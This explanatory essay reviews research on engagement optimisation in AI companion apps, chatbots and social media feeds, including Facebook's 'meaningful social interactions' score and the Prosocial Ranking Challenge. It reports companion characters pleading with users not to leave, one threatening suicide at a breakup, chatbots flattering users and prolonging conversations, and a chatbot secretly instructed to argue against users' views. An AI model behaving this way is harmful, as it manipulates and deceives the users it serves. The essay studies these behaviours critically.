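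Intent is easier to establish for the interface. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Three gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day and had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character. Two rewarded users for turning on notifications. Features like these don't come from training a language model, so the companies must have chosen them.

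Rauh and colleagues also recorded 171 cases in which an app presented its character as human-like, for example by giving it feelings or a job. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text the model wrote, and couldn't separate the two in the remaining 20. When the researchers told the characters they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or questioned the decision, and Nomi's character wrote "Wait, please don't go!" These were single messages from brief visits, so they show what a new user may see, but not how often.

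For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Participants described characters that followed every answer with another question and kept asking for reassurance that the user loved them. One woman said that her companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it, and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created that character and based it on someone with a mental illness in a book, so the threat may have come from the role the model was playing rather than from training for retention, although the company still chose to offer such characters.

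Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Some participants valued what others would call manipulation. One paid $40 because his companion claimed to share his difficulties with family and autism, which he said helped his mental health.

People can also become attached to chatbots that use no tricks to keep them talking. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use. Some users were absorbed in role-play, some in a companion, and others in an endless chain of questions. The researchers attribute the appeal of all three to getting exactly what one wants with very little effort. That appeal would remain if a company removed every plea to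 stay and every daily reward. Because they searched for accounts of addiction, their sample can't show how many users have a problem. They also acknowledge that critics consider the evidence of real impairment too thin to call such use an addiction.

Learned behaviour can change quickly when developers work on it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Eudaimonia*, tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some taken from real conversations and others rewritten from them. They checked whether each reply broke rules against behaviour such as flattery, deferring to mistaken users, or prolonging the conversation beyond what the user asked for. xAI's Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks. Its successor Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September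 2026, and the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%.

The researchers chose messages that had drawn bad replies from older models, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Some of the rules, such as disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, also have little to do with exploitation. Developers could have trained on the opening messages, which had been public since May 2026. But Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had the lowest rates on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, so the improvement seems real. Letting models reason for longer before answering didn't reduce the violations, which suggests that the behaviour depends on what developers train for and won't disappear simply because models become more capable.

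### What approval gets right, and the limits of covert influence

Users also approve of useful answers. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user whose spreadsheet formula fails has good reason to give one. Approval is likely to be a good guide to usefulness when users can check the result themselves. It is a worse guide when they ask whether they treated a friend badly, since agreement feels good and there may be no result to check. The false booking confirmations fall in between, because the user eventually discovers the error, but only after rating the answer.

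Some critics also fear that a company could use a popular chatbot to change people's opinions without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 American voters, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

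Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of that group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page. The mentions were also brief, and the views of people who did receive the argument shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Participants were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, though they used it about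 as much as the others during the study.

Training on approval might even restrain this kind of influence. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert group's conversations and generated openly persuasive replies to them. A reward model, which predicts what users prefer, scored the original covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. A chatbot trained on users' ratings would probably learn not to push an argument on people who had asked about something else.

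The experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company that trained its model to persuade could have a larger effect. The covert chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them. Cheng's participants raised the subject themselves, became more confident that they had been right, and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

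## Ranking and designing for something other than engagement

Companies can rank posts by something other than engagement. Platforms have tried survey answers, quality scores, return visits and buttons for rejecting posts, and outside researchers have tested their own rankings. These measures are also proxies, so switching to one helps only if it fails less often or less badly than engagement does. Facebook made the best-documented attempt in 2018, and its staff soon warned that it had backfired.

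### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He called the new goal "meaningful social interactions" and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the change as a move away from "consuming media in isolation", which Facebook said was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

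In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked documents to report a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new score gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, eight long comments from people insulting each other would earn 240 points, the same as 240 likes on a wedding photograph. CNN Business reports that staff built the first version in just over a month, and that someone asked in an internal note how they could base the weights on rigorous research in so little time. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook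 had done a significant amount of research and tested several versions. She also said the score was no "sea change", since the old ranking already counted likes, comments and shares.

Nieman Lab quotes Zuckerberg saying that changes to Facebook had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, which Fortune (2018) puts at roughly 5%. He said this less than three weeks after announcing the new goal, so the figure is weak evidence of the new ranking's later effects. In tests that August, people still spent less time on the site, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

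Publishers and political parties noticed which posts earned points. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn about a list of things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care were struggling, and Peretti said staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

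These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party can use an algorithm as an excuse for its own nastiness. But Facebook's researchers came to a similar view from their own data, finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the score rewarded heavily.

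In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal experiment from the same year in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, compared with people who kept the old one. Both results could be right. If publishers responded to the new ranking by writing angrier posts, people on the old ranking would have seen those posts too, so the experiment could have missed their effect on satisfaction.

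Staff proposed several remedies, including removing the bonus for posts likely to set off long chains of reshares, which reduced false content in early tests. Facebook did this for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it to all posts "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the interactions score, which Facebook had adopted to improve the feed and was now using to decide whether an improvement could go ahead. In 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. A company spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

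The episode is good evidence that a proxy adopted for users' benefit can go wrong at scale. It is weaker evidence against replacing engagement, because Facebook never did so. The score still counted comments and reshares, which are forms of engagement, and did not measure whether people were glad to have had the conversation.

### Asking people about posts

A survey can supply that missing information. The platform asks a random sample of users about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. Few people answer, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said they were using such surveys. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation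 fell by 12%.

The predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, a post with a predicted answer two standard deviations above average will get actual answers only 0.4 standard deviations above average. A weak signal can still improve a feed that ranks billions of posts, but a platform that gave it a very large weight would mostly be selecting for the model's errors. These models also use engagement data, so they may predict satisfaction partly from the same clicks they are meant to correct for.

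The wording of survey questions also matters. Platforms struggle to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because it produces convenient answers. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way mainly uses users' answers to justify a decision the company has already made.

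Creators can't easily flood a random survey, but they can copy whatever the model has learned to associate with good answers. Even honest answers can have unwelcome effects on a feed, as when the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit removed posts by people's political opponents. Problems like these may take months to appear. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes a study with Meta that adjusts consenting Facebook users' feeds in response to their feedback over several months.

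### Scoring quality

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, software trained on their ratings, or simple rules, and the platform adds or subtracts it in the ranking formula. Platforms score posts for clickbait, nudity, copied material and the reputation of linked websites, among other things.

Ranking for quality often reduces engagement at first, but the loss can reverse. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook switched off some quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the biggest effects. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active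 than other users. As with Facebook's extra notifications, a two-week test would have favoured the version that did worse in the long run.

These results are some of the strongest evidence for using better proxies, because they suggest that giving people what they click on can hurt a company. They don't establish that users were better off, since both companies measured how much people used their products.

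Classifiers often learn something simpler than their designers intended. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a large experiment with alternative feeds, researchers planned to reward nuance but found that their nuance classifier mostly picked out long comments. If they had kept it, the feed would have promoted long comments, and anyone who noticed could have gained visibility by padding theirs.

Somebody also has to decide what quality is. One alternative to leaving this to the company is to promote posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A Facebook study in 2020 found that content with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, and X uses a similar idea to choose which user-written corrections to display. This signal is hard for one side to fake alone, but using it can bury a true statement that appeals to only one side.

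### Inferring value from who comes back

Return visits are harder than clicks to inflate with a single lurid headline. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. It is hard to work out which posts bring somebody back next month. The experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary records don't separate the effects of the feed from differences between people.

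Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the timing of visits. They build on Kleinberg's two selves and assume that the pull of a moreish session fades quickly, while a valuable session keeps drawing the user back for longer. In their model, the rate at which a person opens the app at a given time is

rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The person's ordinary rate of visiting is μ. A session triggers α₁ extra visits on average through its moreishness and α₂ through its value. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the effect of moreishness fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

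Agarwal and colleagues' simulations mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose time is in days, and a moreish session and a valuable one each trigger 0.4 extra visits. Immediately afterwards, the moreish session raises the visit rate by 1.6 a day and the valuable one raises it by 0.4. A day later, the moreish session adds only about 0.03 and the valuable one about 0.15. The two sessions would score the same on a simple count of return visits, but the timing of those visits distinguishes them.

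The system uses this difference to estimate each user's impulsive and reflective tastes, then ranks posts by the reflective ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the system will recover both sets of tastes if the effects fade at different speeds and the content is varied enough. In simulations, their method gave users the greatest benefit available. Ranking by both sets together, as a stand-in for engagement, gave little more than half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

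Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on artificial users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. One test used about a million sessions from a single user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people. The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but a real feed changes in response to past visits.

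More basically, impulses may not fade quickly. The method can't separate the two tastes when their effects fade at the same speed, and the model leaves out long-term addiction. Allcott and colleagues found that habits can last much longer than an impulse. A student who opens Instagram every day for fear of missing out would also look like someone who values it. Companies can also use notifications or daily rewards to bring people back. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making sessions moreish enough that people keep returning.

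*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as fading during extended use, so a well-timed break can increase long-run engagement. This gives a company a selfish reason to suggest breaks, but only to people whose interest fades. Those whose interest never fades may have the most unwanted use.

### Letting users steer

People can also tell a platform what they want by following, muting, blocking or pressing "see less". The platform can act on these choices directly, for example by hiding a blocked account, or use them to train a model that predicts which posts people would reject. Facebook tried the second approach using clicks on the small cross that dismisses a post. According to an internal analysis from 2022, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised Facebook's "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

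On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users touch any control other than the follow button. Leaving the other controls alone doesn't mean users are satisfied. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Most people in the second group brought the counts back, so many users do seem to want them, but the default determined the setting for about a third. A designer who wants to help people with limited self-control will therefore achieve more by changing a default than by adding a setting.

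People also press buttons for strategic reasons. Some report posts to silence an opponent, so some platforms cap the effect of reports or score how trustworthy each user is.

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting users control a recommender in ordinary language. The teacher might ask it not to show quarrels after ten at night. Participants in the workshop thought AI could make controls more flexible in this way, but pointed out that people who rarely press a button may not write requests either.

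### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Most of these results come from the platforms, through publications, leaks or court cases. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternatives from outside the platforms. The researchers held a competition for ranking algorithms, selected three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans who used these sites on a computer. It sent the posts at the top of each feed to the researchers' server, which reordered, replaced or added posts before the user saw them. Two-sevenths of participants, chosen at random, kept the platforms' own rankings.

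The table shows each ranker's effect compared with those rankings. Polarisation and reported experiences are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
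| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
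| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets with varied leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of 40, although that result alone could be due to chance. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not detectably change.

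The decline in experiences is statistically firmer than the fall in polarisation. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and strictly correcting for that many tests would leave the first result significant but not the second. People cooling towards their own party seems to have narrowed the gap between the parties as much as people warming to the other party did.

The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". In the paper's main results, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers, so these changes are roughly 7%, 11% and 11%. Combined use of the three sites fell by 0.19 minutes, which could be due to chance. The subtitle is therefore defensible for the total but not for Facebook.

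The paper presents its headline figures as covering all five rankers, but they match its results for the two bridging rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the five separate results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same directions as the headline figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

Even so, several rankers increased use of X, which suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise use. Stray and colleagues conclude that no one should assume a platform has already found the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's, and some changes may serve both.

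The experiment is only indirect evidence about exploitation, because nobody asked participants whether they regretted the time they spent. The time they no longer spent on Facebook may have been unwanted or the best part of the visit. The extension didn't work on phones, so people may have shifted some of their use to them.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a narrower experiment on X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. These made up about a tenth of the average feed. For a week, one group saw 91% fewer of them than its control group did, and ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the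 opposing party on a 100-point scale. Another group saw 23% more of them and ended up 2.5 points colder. People felt less angry and sad while scrolling when the flagged posts were further down the feed, but reported no difference in their emotions over the whole week.

Piccardi's 2.1-point change measures only feelings towards the other party, while the 1.5-point change that Stray and colleagues call similar also counts cooling towards people's own party. Demoting a specific kind of hostile post may therefore work better than promoting constructive ones. The challenge provides weak evidence for this too. Promoting constructive posts detectably reduced polarisation only when the ranker also demoted hostile ones, but the difference between those two rankers could be chance.

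Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, but this should give a platform little reassurance. They had told participants to use X every day, which limits what the experiment can show about voluntary use. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A drop of a sixth would matter commercially, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced engagement, while the ranker in the challenge that demoted them increased use of X. Nobody yet knows which result would hold if X itself made the change.

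### Better proxies and harder optimisation

Cunningham and colleagues believe that platforms could make much more use of these signals, and see the most promise in surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality. Others argue that any fixed proxy will fail once a company optimises for it hard enough, and that a survey score will fail as the interactions score did.

The two sides draw on evidence from very different levels of optimisation pressure. In the challenge, researchers set the ranking rules largely by hand, each ranker altered the feeds of fewer than 1,500 people, and creators had no reason to adapt. Facebook applied its interactions score to a feed with more than two billion users, and publishers and political parties had years to learn what it rewarded. The encouraging results therefore come mostly from weak optimisation and the worst failure from strong optimisation,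 as both sides would have predicted.

Facebook's quality terms are the main exception. They were still increasing activity after two years, even though spammers had a strong incentive to evade them. Staff presumably kept revising them, which is one way to avoid the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

A company needs a separate measure to tell when a proxy should be revised. Broad outcomes are little use for this. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes nearly 18,000 survey respondents in each group. Narrower outcomes are easier to change. For example, platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but find it hard to improve teenagers' general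 well-being. The time limits that people set for themselves would be a suitably narrow measure of unwanted use.

A measure should also cover the people most at risk, because a 1% average change may come from a 10% change among a tenth of users. YouTube has worked on a version of its recommender that reduces "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who see the most of it.

A company then has to act on the measure. Within months of the 2018 change, Facebook had surveys, complaints and memos describing the problem, but its managers still judged remedies by their effect on the interactions score. OpenAI had warnings from its testers but followed the A/B results instead. If a company lets its proxy overrule the evidence against it, the pessimists are probably right about what will happen, whichever proxy it picks. They have a weaker case against a company that keeps checking its proxy and is willing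 to accept a lower score.

Companies may already have the data to test whether a survey-based ranking still reflects viewers' satisfaction when it is heavily optimised. YouTube has described using predicted survey answers in its ranking since 2019. It could compare the predictions for its top-ranked videos with viewers' actual answers each year. If actual ratings fall further below the predictions over time, creators or the ranking system have learned to raise predicted ratings without satisfying viewers.
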